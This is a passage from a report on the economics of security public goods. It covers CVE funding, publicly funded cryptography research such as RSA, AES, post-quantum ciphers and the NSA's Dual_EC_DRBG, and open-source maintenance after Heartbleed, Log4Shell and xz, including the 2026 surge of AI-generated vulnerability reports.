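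The number of new CVEs has risen much further since then, partly because AI tools help people find flaws. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* cites a count of 88,601 CVEs in 2026 through 29 October, up 125.3% from the same period in 2025. At its 2025 pace, NIST would have enriched about 35,000 entries by then, or two in five.

The pace was still increasing. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, counts just over 67,000 entries by 18 September. If the two counts are comparable, the programme published more than 500 entries a day in the six weeks after that date, compared with about 260 a day earlier in the year. CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said in August that CVE "will find a way to scale", according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’*.

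### A framework without targets

CISA published a plan for better CVE records in September 2026. The agency calls CVE an "essential public good" and divides quality into four areas: how the programme is governed, who takes part, its technical systems and the content of the records. It suggests metrics for each area, such as how often records need correcting after publication, but sets no targets or deadlines.

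Specialists spoke politely about the aims of CISA's plan but had doubts about the rest of it. In IT Pro's *How CISA plans to shake up the CVE program*, Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck asked what error rate is acceptable and how quickly an entry should be enriched. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck told Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, that many of the suggested measures could be calculated today but nobody publishes them.

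Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on product identifiers, said he supported everything in the plan but complained that a large and growing share of new records lack a machine-readable software identifier. Scanners need this identifier to match a flaw to the programs on a computer, and the NVD used to add it during enrichment. Without it, a scanner that depends on public data can miss a flaw for months after its record appears.

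### What commercial databases sell

Companies were selling vulnerability data long before NIST cut back. Their databases include flaws that have no CVE number, some because CVE's rules exclude them. They also sell faster analysis, corrected product lists and evidence of whether attackers are using a flaw. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) quotes Matt Hartman of the Merlin Group, who says that a CVE number shows only that a flaw exists, while defenders need to know whether attackers can exploit it and what it affects. The subscriptions offer roughly that information. Sellers rarely publish their prices, so it is hard to say how much customers spend to fill the gap NIST has left.

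One could argue from these sales that vulnerability data is not a public good. If customers will pay for enrichment, perhaps the government never needed to provide it, and the free NVD was just keeping private sellers out of the market.

This is partly right for enrichment. A company can sell its analysis only to subscribers, who benefit whether or not others have it, as with the service that monitors each customer's own copy of shared code. But private supply is wasteful because companies repeat the same work. Suppose NIST leaves 50,000 entries a year unenriched and analysing each one costs $100. NIST could do the work once for $5 million. If ten companies each do it for their own customers, they spend $50 million in total, and a small hospital without a subscription still doesn't get the analysis.

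The ten companies could each pay NIST $500,000 instead and save $4.5 million. This should appeal to companies that only need the data for their scanners, but those that sell the data would be paying for a free alternative to their own product.

The argument is much weaker for the list of CVE identifiers. Commercial databases use these identifiers too, because customers have to match the data to their scanners and to software makers' warnings. Their sales show that companies can make money by adding information to a shared list, but not that anyone would have paid to create the list or would keep it open to non-customers.

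Public and private supply also partly overlap. Vulnrichment is CISA's own project for filling in missing details, and VulnCheck has been its largest private contributor. A company can find it worthwhile to give some data away, perhaps because the reputation it earns helps it sell the rest.

### Should the industry pay?

One argument for industry funding is that companies that sell security products depend on the list, and it costs very little compared with their revenue. One or two of the largest software companies could probably justify paying for it alone, like the firm in the earlier example that was big enough to buy the audit for everyone. Funding from several countries would also make the list less vulnerable to a budget dispute in Washington, and might reassure Europeans who, according to CSO Online, dislike sending technical data directly to a system funded by the US government.

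A commenter on KrebsOnSecurity's report suggested charging software makers for each flaw in their products, so that those who write worse software pay more. With 100,000 entries a year, a fee of about $580 would raise the full $57.8 million. The appeal is that the fee would make companies pay for an externality, but companies report most flaws voluntarily, and a fee would give them a reason to report fewer or to combine several in one entry. Many entries also concern open-source software, whose maintainers are often unpaid.

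Voluntary donations avoid these problems, but they let companies benefit without contributing and may give the largest donors influence over how the list treats their products. Government funding makes CVE independent of software companies but dependent on a single agency that has lost staff and money. The 2025 scare did not show whether companies would have taken over the funding, because CISA extended the contract within about a day.

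A compulsory levy might work better than either. Since 2002, American law has made listed companies pay for the private body that writes their accounting standards. That body used to rely on voluntary contributions. A similar levy on large software and security companies would stop them from free-riding, and it would not discourage disclosure if it were based on company size rather than the number of flaws reported. Congress would still have to act, and the levy would reach foreign companies only if they did enough business in the United States.

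### The four questions

The US government pays for the shared list of vulnerabilities and for NIST's additions to it. Companies also sell vulnerability data.

| | CVE identifiers | NVD enrichment | Commercial vulnerability data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the loss fall on the buyer? | Only partly; the government runs many computers, but most of the harm from flaws falls on others | Only partly, for the same reason | Largely, when a company buys data to protect its own systems |
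| Can others benefit without paying? | Yes, and the list is worth more when they do | Yes, anyone can download it | Mostly no, because the seller can restrict it to subscribers |
| Can the buyer tell whether it works? | It can count entries, but there are few public measures of their quality | It can count enriched entries, but not the attacks they helped prevent | It can compare speed and coverage with the free data, but not attacks prevented |
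| Does anything require it? | No law required the government to fund it as of early November 2026 | NIST decides how much to enrich | Rarely, though card-network rules require many merchants to buy scans that use such data |

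## Cryptography research and public funding

NIST, the agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, also chooses many of the ciphers used worldwide to protect data. A cipher is a method of scrambling data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Companies build ciphers into the phones, payment terminals and office software they sell, but government grants paid for some of the most important research, and anyone can use the main ciphers for free.

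### Who paid for public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a key first, usually by sending it with a courier. This became impractical as networks grew. A network of 1,000 people needs 499,500 keys if each pair has its own.

*New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) proposed giving each person two keys, a public one for locking messages and a private one for opening them. Anyone could look up the public key in a directory, but working out the private key from it would take far too long. The paper had no practical example of such a pair. *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1978) supplied one.

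Their method, RSA, relies on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is much easier than recovering them from the product. A toy version starts with 3 and 11, whose product is 33. The public key is 33 and a second number, 3. To send the message "4", the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power of 7, the private key, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. The 7 works because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, so anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can find it. Rivest and colleagues recommended primes of 100 digits each to make this factoring impractical.

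Diffie and Hellman had partial support from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American university research. Rivest and colleagues had grants from the NSF and the Office of Naval Research. Both papers credit these funders on the first page, and neither credits a company.

Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British intelligence agency, had made the same discoveries a few years earlier, also with public money. GCHQ kept its work secret until the late 1990s, so nobody could build a product on it. The American grants were useful to industry because the researchers published their results.

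### From patent to product

MIT received a patent on RSA in September 1983 and licensed it exclusively to a company the three inventors had founded. The US government kept some rights in the invention because it had helped pay for it.

The company nearly failed, and Bidzos (2022) recalls in *Inside the Encryption Wars* that by 1985 the market was "not as ready as thought" and money was running out. He joined the next year and later ran the company. According to the Computer History Museum's *Rivest, Ron oral history*, computers were not yet fast enough for the method. The company had planned an encryption chip, but Bidzos told the German magazine c't that there was never a market for it. The company got its first contract in July 1986 from Lotus, a software company that wanted to protect email.

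In 1987 the company released BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies could build into their own software. Microsoft, Apple and Sun signed up in 1991, and the browser maker Netscape in 1994. In *On the growth of cryptography*, Rivest (2026) credits the web with turning cryptography from a mainly military business into a mainly commercial one.

The company signed Netscape 11 years into its 17-year patent. An investor who had paid for the research in 1976 would have waited 18 years for a mass market, without knowing whether one would ever emerge. Even those who invested in the company after the discovery grew impatient within two years.

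The invention was profitable despite the delay. Bidzos says that by 1997 the patent had earned MIT more than any other in the university's history, through MIT's shares in the company. In the United States, the patent let the company exclude people who didn't pay, which is unusual for mathematics. RSA Security (2000) gave up enforcing the patent two weeks before it expired, but kept the copyright in its own software. Selling encryption could therefore be very profitable once the public had taken the early risk.

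### How NIST ran the AES competition

RSA is slow, so computers typically use a public-key method to agree on a key and then switch to a faster cipher in which both sides use that key. From 1977, the American standard for such ciphers was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM developed.

A DES key has 56 bits, so there are about 72 quadrillion possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000.

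By then NIST was looking for a successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and had asked for candidates on 12 September 1997. Each cipher had to support keys of at least 128 bits, and its designers had to publish every detail of it and give up royalties if it won. Fifteen candidates, from companies and universities in several countries, met the conditions.

NIST then invited everyone, including rival designers, to attack the entries. At the first conference, in August 1998, a group that included Bruce Schneier and Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of the RSA algorithm, found a serious weakness in Deutsche Telekom's entry. A year later NIST cut the list to five finalists. IBM and the company RSA each had one, Schneier had co-designed a third, and Ross Anderson, whose work on cash machines helped found the economics of security, had co-designed a fourth.

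The fifth was Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. In an informal poll at the last conference, it received 86 favourable votes, against 59 for Anderson's cipher and 31 for Schneier's. NIST chose it in October 2000, citing its combination of security and speed, and published the standard in late 2001. A machine that could try every DES key in a day would take about 13 billion billion years to try every 128-bit AES key.

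The competition was a cheap way for NIST to get experts to attack the ciphers. Winning would bring a designer prestige, and each flaw a designer found in a rival's cipher improved their chances. NIST didn't have to hire them or judge in advance who was likely to find something. But these incentives work only on people who would rather publish a flaw than use it. An intelligence agency that found a weakness in the winner might have kept it secret.

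### What the standard was worth

NIST later commissioned a study of the standard's economic benefit. For *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017*, Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018) surveyed organisations that make or use encryption about the costs they had avoided because the standard existed. Only 74 of the 169 respondents gave answers that the researchers could convert into monetary values. The researchers extrapolated from those answers, first to all the respondents and then to selected sectors of the American economy.

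| Basis of the estimate | Net benefit in 2017 value | Benefit per dollar NIST spent |
|---|---|---|
| 74 respondents with usable figures | about $3.5bn | $29 |
| All 169 respondents | $8.8bn | $70 |
| Selected sectors of the US economy | $250.5bn | $1,976 |

The study gives the first figure as $844.5 million, valued as of 1996. The table compounds it to 2017 at 7% a year, the government's cost of capital, to make the rows comparable.

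NIST advertised the $250 billion as a minimum, and Leech and colleagues also call their estimates lower bounds. But the respondents' figures account for only about 1.4% of the total, and the rest depends on how well the respondents represent everyone else. Trade associations passed the survey to their members, and organisations that had benefited from AES may have been more willing to fill it in. Respondents also had to imagine two decades without AES, in which somebody else might have produced a good free cipher. Schneier (2018), in *AES Resulted in a $250-Billion Economic Benefit*, wrote that he had "no idea how to even begin to assess the quality of the study".

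The ratio also overstates the return because it compares the benefits with NIST's spending, about $2.6 million a year adjusted for inflation, and leaves out what the designers and attackers spent.

The smallest figure is still hard to dismiss, because AES would have returned almost $3 for each dollar NIST spent even if the 74 respondents had overstated their benefits tenfold and nobody else had benefited. The $250 billion estimate is too speculative for comparing AES with other public projects.

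Few of the survey's respondents had felt a need for keys stronger than those of triple DES, a stopgap that runs the old DES cipher three times, and high switching costs delayed their move to AES. This is some evidence that customers might have taken a long time to ask NIST for a new cipher.

Once AES was a standard, products based on it were easy to sell. Federal agencies generally have to buy encryption that has passed NIST's validation programme, so vendors pay laboratories to test their products. Most other users get AES in a browser, a phone or a free library such as OpenSSL, and never pay for it separately.

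### Ciphers for the quantum era

A large enough quantum computer could factor the numbers that protect RSA messages. Nobody has publicly demonstrated one, but a spy can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once such a machine exists. Secrets that must be kept for decades therefore need protection before then.

In December 2016 NIST called for post-quantum ciphers, which run on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum ones. It accepted 69 submissions and again let anyone try to break them. In July 2022 it chose four to standardize and kept four others, including SIKE, under study as possible additions. SIKE's designers included researchers from Microsoft and Amazon. It was attractive because its keys were unusually small, and the idea behind it had withstood eleven years of scrutiny.

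Less than a month later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack on SIKE. Their program recovered a key for the weakest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core, with no quantum computer. The attack drew on a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997 for unrelated reasons.

The attack was valuable because it came before organisations had adopted SIKE. Suppose 1,000 of them would each have spent $100,000 replacing it later, and that a mathematician who works on the cipher for a year costs $200,000 and has a 2% chance of finding the flaw. The expected saving is $2 million in total but only $2,000 for each organisation, so none of them would hire the mathematician. A customer would also have had trouble specifying the job, since few cryptographers suspected that Kani's theorem was relevant.

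Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a deliberately small version of SIKE. With a prize like this, the sponsor doesn't have to pick the right mathematician in advance, because it pays only for success. But for someone deciding whether to spend a year on the problem, a 2% chance of winning $50,000 is worth only $1,000 on average, which can add to a university salary but not replace it.

NIST published the first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, one for agreeing on keys and two for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. In March 2025 it chose HQC as a backup method for agreeing on keys. HQC relies on different mathematics from the main standard, so a single discovery is less likely to defeat both.

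### Are companies buying post-quantum products?

By late 2025, more than half of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare, which carries data for millions of websites, used post-quantum methods to agree on keys. This is weak evidence of demand, however, because browser makers had switched the protection on in free updates, and most of the people it protects probably don't know they have it.

There is less evidence of purchases, and much of it concerns rules. The NSA wants new equipment for national security systems to support post-quantum ciphers from January 2027, which gives suppliers a reason to add them. In 2024 the White House estimated that converting other federal systems by 2035 would cost $7.1 billion. Since March 2025, the payment-card standard PCI DSS has required companies to keep a list of the ciphers they use and review it every year. This creates demand for software that finds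 old ciphers, though the standard doesn't require post-quantum ones.

In 2025, Keyfactor, which makes software for managing digital certificates, acquired one such seller, InfoSec Global. The deal shows that Keyfactor expected customers, but it doesn't show how many there were. Sales will remain hard to count because vendors tend to include the new ciphers in ordinary upgrades, so a company that replaces its firewall in 2026 may get post-quantum encryption without asking for it.

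### The NSA and Dual_EC_DRBG

Government funding of cryptography research has a drawback when the funding agency also wants to read other people's messages, as the NSA does. According to Rivest, the US government at first tried to limit public research on cryptography, including through arms-export rules in 1977, although the NSF and the Navy were funding it. Reason's *Data Privacy* describes an NSA campaign for more influence over government funding of cryptographic research and for the power to classify the results.

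The NSA could also influence what companies sold. Encryption software makes keys from random numbers, so an attacker who can predict the numbers doesn't need to break the cipher. In 2006 NIST standardised Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating these numbers. It used two fixed points on a mathematical curve, and the NSA had supplied them. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number linking them and used it, with a little of the output, to predict everything the generator produced next.

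In September 2013 the New York Times reported that the NSA had planted such a back door, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. NIST then advised against using the method. The blog of Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, calls the back door's existence "fairly certain".

That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in BSAFE (Menn, 2013, *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*). The report relied on two unnamed sources. Tom's Guide's *NSA Paid RSA $10 Million to Use Flawed Security Standard* puts the BSAFE division's revenue for the previous year at $27.5 million, so the payment would have equaled 36% of that.

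RSA categorically denied making a secret contract to build in a known flaw. In a statement that GeekWire reprinted, it said it chose the default generator in 2004, when the NSA had "a trusted role" in efforts to strengthen encryption. When doubts arose in 2007, RSA kept relying on NIST's judgement. It also noted that users could choose another generator.

In its statement, RSA does not deny that the NSA paid $10 million. It refused to discuss the details of customer contracts, and its denial concerns what it knew and intended. Some of Menn's sources support that denial, saying that officials had misled the company. Some of RSA's dealings with the agency were also public. Computerworld notes that RSA announced in March 2006 that the NSA had chosen BSAFE for a classified project. The available evidence makes a payment plausible but doesn't establish that RSA knew about the back door.

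RSA relied on NIST's approval of the method, but according to GeekWire, the NSA had used RSA's adoption as an argument for NIST to standardise it. Each organisation could then treat the other's decision as a sign of quality, and neither provided an independent check.

An open competition would have made this harder. The NSA took part in the AES competition too, but it published its hardware tests of the finalists, and the winning design came from two Belgians who had explained every design choice. The warning about Dual_EC_DRBG also came from people outside government, whose employer could afford to let them study it.

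### What companies and donors pay for

Companies do employ cryptographers. IBM developed DES, and its researchers later helped design three of the four post-quantum ciphers that NIST chose in 2022. Earlier that year, an IBM researcher, Ward Beullens, broke Rainbow, another finalist, in a weekend on a laptop. IBM, Microsoft and Google run so many computers that they bear a sizeable share of the losses from a bad cipher. This gives them a reason to fund research themselves, just as a very large firm might pay for an audit of shared code by itself. They also hire cryptographers whom universities trained with public money.

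A small company can support itself through cryptographic research if it can charge for the results. Paul Kocher, who told his story to the Charles Babbage Institute in 2023, founded one such company, Cryptography Research. It discovered that the electricity a chip uses can reveal its secret keys. It patented ways to prevent this and licensed them to chip makers, who could test the attack on their own products and so knew what they were paying for. In 2011 the company merged with Rambus, a chip-technology business.

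Let's Encrypt is a different kind of exception because it gives away certificates, which companies had sold for years. A browser needs to know that a public key belongs to the website it is visiting, and a certificate is a signed statement of this from an organisation the browser trusts. Loren Kohnfelder, an MIT undergraduate, proposed certificates in 1978, and in 1995 RSA set up a separate company, Verisign, to sell them.

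Many small websites did not buy certificates, because the owner had to pay and fill in forms while much of the benefit went to visitors. In 2015 a charity backed by Mozilla, Cisco, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others began issuing free certificates automatically. It now covers hundreds of millions of websites on a budget of a few million dollars a year, or a few cents per site at most. Sponsors such as browser makers and hosting companies gain from a safer web, and the budget is small enough for a handful of them to fund even though everyone else benefits without paying.

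Companies have continued to sell certificates since Let's Encrypt launched, including ones that vouch for the identity of the organisation behind a site, along with software to manage large numbers of certificates. Let's Encrypt did not have to fund the underlying mathematics. Its donations pay to run a cheap automated service, which is easier to budget for than research that may find nothing.

### Research funding in 2026

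American research funding has become less certain. The White House asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by more than half for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Congress instead approved about $8.75 billion, roughly 3% less than the year before. The NSF also cancelled more than a thousand existing grants in 2025. Cryptography receives a small part of the NSF's budget, so these totals don't show how cryptography researchers fared.

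Other countries make up for some of this. Belgian researchers designed AES and broke SIKE, and American companies benefited from both. Governments can free-ride on one another's research much as companies do, so each is tempted to fund too little. The damage from a cut would also be slow to appear. RSA took 16 years to get from a published paper to the browser, and customers choosing software in 2026 can't tell when a discovery is missing because the research wasn't funded.

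### The four questions

| | Designing and attacking ciphers | Encryption products | Website certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the loss fall on the buyer? | Only a small part, except for governments and the largest companies | Partly; people whose data the buyer holds share the harm | Partly; the site's visitors bear much of the harm |
| Can others benefit without paying? | Yes, once the work is public, unless a patent prevents it | A seller can exclude non-payers, but free software offers the same ciphers | A seller can charge for each one, but Let's Encrypt does not |
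| Can the buyer tell whether it works? | A successful attack is easy to verify, but years without one prove little | It can check which cipher a product uses, but may miss a back door | Largely, because browsers reject invalid ones |
| Does anything require it? | Rarely | Federal purchasing rules and card-network contracts often do | Browsers warn visitors about sites without one |

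## Open-source security after Heartbleed

A strong cipher doesn't protect data if the software that runs it leaks the key. Much of the web uses a library called OpenSSL to encrypt connections between browsers and websites. OpenSSL is open source, so anyone can read, use and change its code for free. In April 2014 its developers announced Heartbleed, a flaw that had let attackers read passwords and keys from web servers for two years.

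Companies had built products on OpenSSL while paying little towards its upkeep. After Heartbleed, they gave more to OpenSSL and similar projects. By 2026 AI had made flaws easy to find, and many of these projects did not have enough people to fix them.

### How Heartbleed worked

A browser and a server can keep an encrypted connection open by exchanging "heartbeat" messages. One side sends a piece of text and states its length, and the other side sends the text back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a single letter, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and get back the letter along with nearly 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to it in the server's memory.

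Each request could return worthless data, but attackers could repeat it as often as they liked. Communications of the ACM reports that one researcher obtained a server's private key after 2.5 million requests, and another after 100,000. An attacker with the key can impersonate the website.

Schneier on Security's *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014) says half a million websites used OpenSSL. A German graduate student, working as an unpaid volunteer, made the mistake that caused Heartbleed in 2011. Stephen Henson, a British consultant, reviewed the student's code at about 11 o'clock on New Year's Eve and added it to OpenSSL without noticing the problem. The fix was simple, but website owners also had to replace their keys and certificates, and users had to change their passwords.

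### What OpenSSL's customers paid for

Eleven developers worked on OpenSSL in 2014, but only Henson did so full-time. A small foundation raised money for the project. According to MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?* (2014), the foundation had received $2,000 in donations the year before and had never taken in more than $1 million a year from consulting and support.

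In Portside's *How Heartbleed Broke the Internet*, Steve Marquess, who handled the foundation's money, explains that OpenSSL's customers paid for "specific deliverables". This left no room for "code audits, security reviews, refactoring" (reorganising code, without changing what it does, to make it easier to understand and check for mistakes). OpenSSL had never had a security audit.

Marquess described the contracts in an essay that Zeus News has preserved.

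| What the customer paid for | What other users got |
|---|---|
| Support | Somewhat faster fixes for problems the developers would usually have fixed anyway |
| A new feature of general interest | The feature |
| Validation under the federal standard FIPS 140-2 | Little, and the work took developers away from the main code |
| Adapting OpenSSL to the customer's own system | Little or nothing |

US Defense Department agencies had paid for OpenSSL's FIPS validation for over a decade. Marquess wrote that this work did nothing for OpenSSL's overall quality and arguably made the code worse. The department used OpenSSL widely, so it had a strong interest in the code's quality, but it paid for compliance.

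Suppose a developer has 100 hours to spare. A bank offers $25,000 for a feature that only the bank needs. Reviewing the main code would be worth $50 to each of 10,000 companies, or $500,000 in total, but no company will pay $25,000 for a benefit of $50. The developer needs an income, so they build the feature. This is the free-riding problem from the earlier audit example, except that a paying customer now takes up the time of someone who could have done the review. But without paying customers, the developer might have taken a job elsewhere and done neither.

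OpenSSL's developers were short of time. The foundation charged $250 an hour and had signed contracts for about $100,000 of work, or 400 hours, that nobody was free to do. Clients asked whether more money would help, and Marquess sometimes had to turn them away. More money could not quickly produce an expert on the code, although steadier funding in earlier years might have paid to train a few.

An audit might not have caught Heartbleed. Marquess pointed out that academics had studied OpenSSL closely for years, and that finding such a serious flaw would have made any of them famous. He added that wealthy companies make similar mistakes, citing Apple's "goto fail" bug, which broke a security check in the company's own encryption software.

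### What changed at OpenSSL

In the week after the publicity about OpenSSL's finances, roughly 200 people donated about $9,000, mostly in gifts of $5 or $10. At the foundation's consulting rate, that would buy 36 hours of work. Marquess thought that OpenSSL needed at least six full-time developers and that the companies and governments using it should pay for them.

Later that month, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects with money from companies, launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative. OpenForum Europe reports that 19 companies committed almost $4 million, an average of about $200,000. The initiative paid two developers to work on OpenSSL full-time for three years. OpenSSL's own foundation used donations and some of its commercial revenue to pay two more.

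By March 2015, OpenSSL had four full-time developers instead of one. Marquess told Krebs on Security (2015) that the developers were doing "just what needs to be done" rather than whatever brought in revenue. They had started a major overhaul of the code, were preparing for a large audit, and were finding flaws themselves. The improvement cost little compared with what companies spend on security.

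Developers of the OpenBSD operating system started their own version of OpenSSL, called LibreSSL, and Google started another, called BoringSSL. OpenForum Europe saw this as healthy competition, whereas Communications of the ACM warned that it could leave each version with fewer supporters. A company as large as Google can afford to maintain its own version, but that work is less useful to organisations that keep using OpenSSL.

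### Why Log4Shell and xz still happened

In December 2021, developers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free library that many programs use to record what they do. Log4j treated certain text as an instruction to fetch something from another computer. An attacker could type that text into a login form or chat window, and a vulnerable program that recorded it might then run the attacker's code. The flaw exposed hundreds of millions of devices (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

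Volunteers maintained Log4j under the Apache Software Foundation. A maintainer decides what goes into an open-source project and fixes its flaws, often without pay. Help Net Security's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* gives the Apache foundation's 2024 income as $2.4 million, less than 1% of the Linux Foundation's $292 million.

The money raised after Heartbleed went to a limited number of projects that donors had identified as critical. The security expert Chris Wysopal warned in 2014 that nobody could gauge how important each piece of internet software was. Log4j was often buried inside other products, so many companies first had to find out whether they were using it.

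Publicity also affects which projects get money. In 2014, Portside's article described Dnsmasq, network software that ran on hundreds of millions of phones and home routers. No famous flaw had drawn donors to the project. Its developer, Simon Kelley, had only recently left his day job for a nine-month contract with the internet provider Comcast, and he did not know who would pay him the following year.

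The xz case in 2024 was a deliberate attack. The xz project provides compression software for Linux, and its main maintainer, Lasse Collin, had described it as an unpaid hobby. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years while other accounts, probably part of the same scheme, complained that Collin was too slow. Collin gave Jia Tan more control, and in February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden back door.

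Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor the following month after noticing that logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. By then only a few versions of Linux, mostly experimental ones, included it. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* says the backdoor could have given attackers administrative control of millions of systems.

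Reviewers could easily have missed the back door in an ordinary code review, because Jia Tan hid parts of it in test files and in the packaged release. Paying a second trusted maintainer might have helped more, since Collin would have had less need for a stranger's help. The 2014 donors were mainly trying to prevent honest mistakes.

Two newer organisations have since widened the effort. One is the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which the Linux Foundation set up in 2020. It publishes guides, tools and a baseline of security practices. In May 2026, it announced that dozens of projects had reached the baseline during a recent campaign (OpenSSF, 2026). The guides are free, but volunteers still have to find time to follow them.

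Alpha-Omega, which Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business began funding in 2022, pays for audits and security staff. By March 2026 it had made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). That is around $5 million a year. FOSS Force's *Akrites Puts Up a United Front Against AI-Wielding Black Hats* (2026) cites an estimate that 96% of codebases contain open-source software.

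### Paying strangers to find flaws

Companies can also buy security work on open-source code through bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. The sponsor publishes which software it wants tested and how much it will pay, usually more for more dangerous flaws. A researcher reports a flaw privately, engineers try to reproduce it, and the sponsor pays if the flaw is real.

Like Microsoft's prize for breaking SIKE, a bug bounty doesn't require the sponsor to pick the right person in advance. But the reward goes to the finder, and the people who check the report and repair the code may get nothing. That mattered less when a convincing report took days of skilled work, because few people would write one without a good chance of being right.

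Suppose AI lets someone produce a report for $1, with a 1% chance of winning $500. A hundred reports cost $100 and earn $500 on average, so sending them is profitable. If each takes a maintainer an hour to check, the project spends 100 hours to learn about one flaw on average. At OpenSSL's old consulting rate, that time would be worth $25,000. The wasted hours are an externality, because the sender doesn't pay for them.

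Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a free tool for transferring data, began offering bug bounties in April 2019 with help from HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. He ended them on 31 January 2026. In his blog post *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he calls the decision an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in open-source projects, paused payouts that spring. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne as saying that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted". The pause left Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, without the money for its rewards.

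On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws under its open-source bounty programme. In *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, Markovic (2026) attributes this to a surge of invalid, AI-generated reports. Google promised an update by the first quarter of 2027. The programme still takes supply-chain reports, which concern ways to tamper with software before it reaches users (Tom's Hardware, *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop*). Intel also suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 per flaw, but did not confirm that AI was the reason.

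Bug bounties in general have not collapsed. Google paid a record $17.1 million across its programmes in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, according to SecurityWeek. Unlike most volunteer projects, a company of that size can pay engineers to sort the reports and fix its products.

Projects could also ask for a deposit, refunded unless the report is invalid. In the example, a $20 deposit would make the sender lose money on average. It would also discourage some honest beginners, and maintainers would have to settle arguments about which reports were valid.

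### More real flaws than people to fix them

Ending rewards does little to reduce the number of real flaws that people report for free. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, reports that in the spring of 2026 AI companies gave selected organisations access to models that were much better at finding flaws, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF said that maintainers were now receiving large numbers of valid findings, and that even Stenberg had come to see the value of the tools.

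Valid reports can still waste time if several people send the same one. In May Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the project's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same tools kept reporting the same flaws.

OpenSSL said in Infosecurity Magazine that it received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and as many as 70 by the autumn of 2026. Over twelve months it received a little over 400 vulnerability reports, of which 43 led to a published CVE. The others also needed an expert's attention, sometimes more of it, because proving that nobody can exploit a flaw is often harder than proving that somebody can. If each report takes a day, 400 would occupy nearly two engineers for a year.

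Anthropic's figures show a similar shortage of people. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the following counts for Anthropic's work on 281 open-source projects up to 22 May 2026.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Judged real | 1,726 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 |
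| Fixed in the original project | 97 |

Maintainers had fixed about 6% of the flaws reported to them. That share was likely to rise, since many of the reports were recent and fixes take time. The biggest drop in numbers came at the earlier review stage, where outside firms had checked only 8% of the candidate flaws. A message on the Openwall mailing list (2026) quotes Anthropic calling human review "the rate limiting step". Outsiders can verify little of this while the flaws remain secret. The Atlantic Council found that Anthropic had revealed details of only 27 of 1,611 entries.

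By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months of scanning and had checked about 6,000 by hand, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026). Some maintainers asked to see the rest without waiting for review, and Anthropic sent them about 5,000 reports. In October, it launched OSS Scanner, which scans important open-source projects for free and sends maintainers an AI model's reports without human review.

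Anthropic's reports appear to be good. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* says penetration testers assessed 97 findings the scanner had rated high or critical. Anthropic said 85 met its criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine duplicates and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better. OpenSSL's own rate of about one CVE in ten reports is much lower because it includes reports from every sender and counts only flaws that resulted in a CVE.

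Anthropic recommends the scanner for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which excludes many of the projects with the least money. Anthropic also benefits from the work because it relies on open-source code and sells a scanning product, Claude Security, which the free service may help advertise.

### Who pays for the fixes

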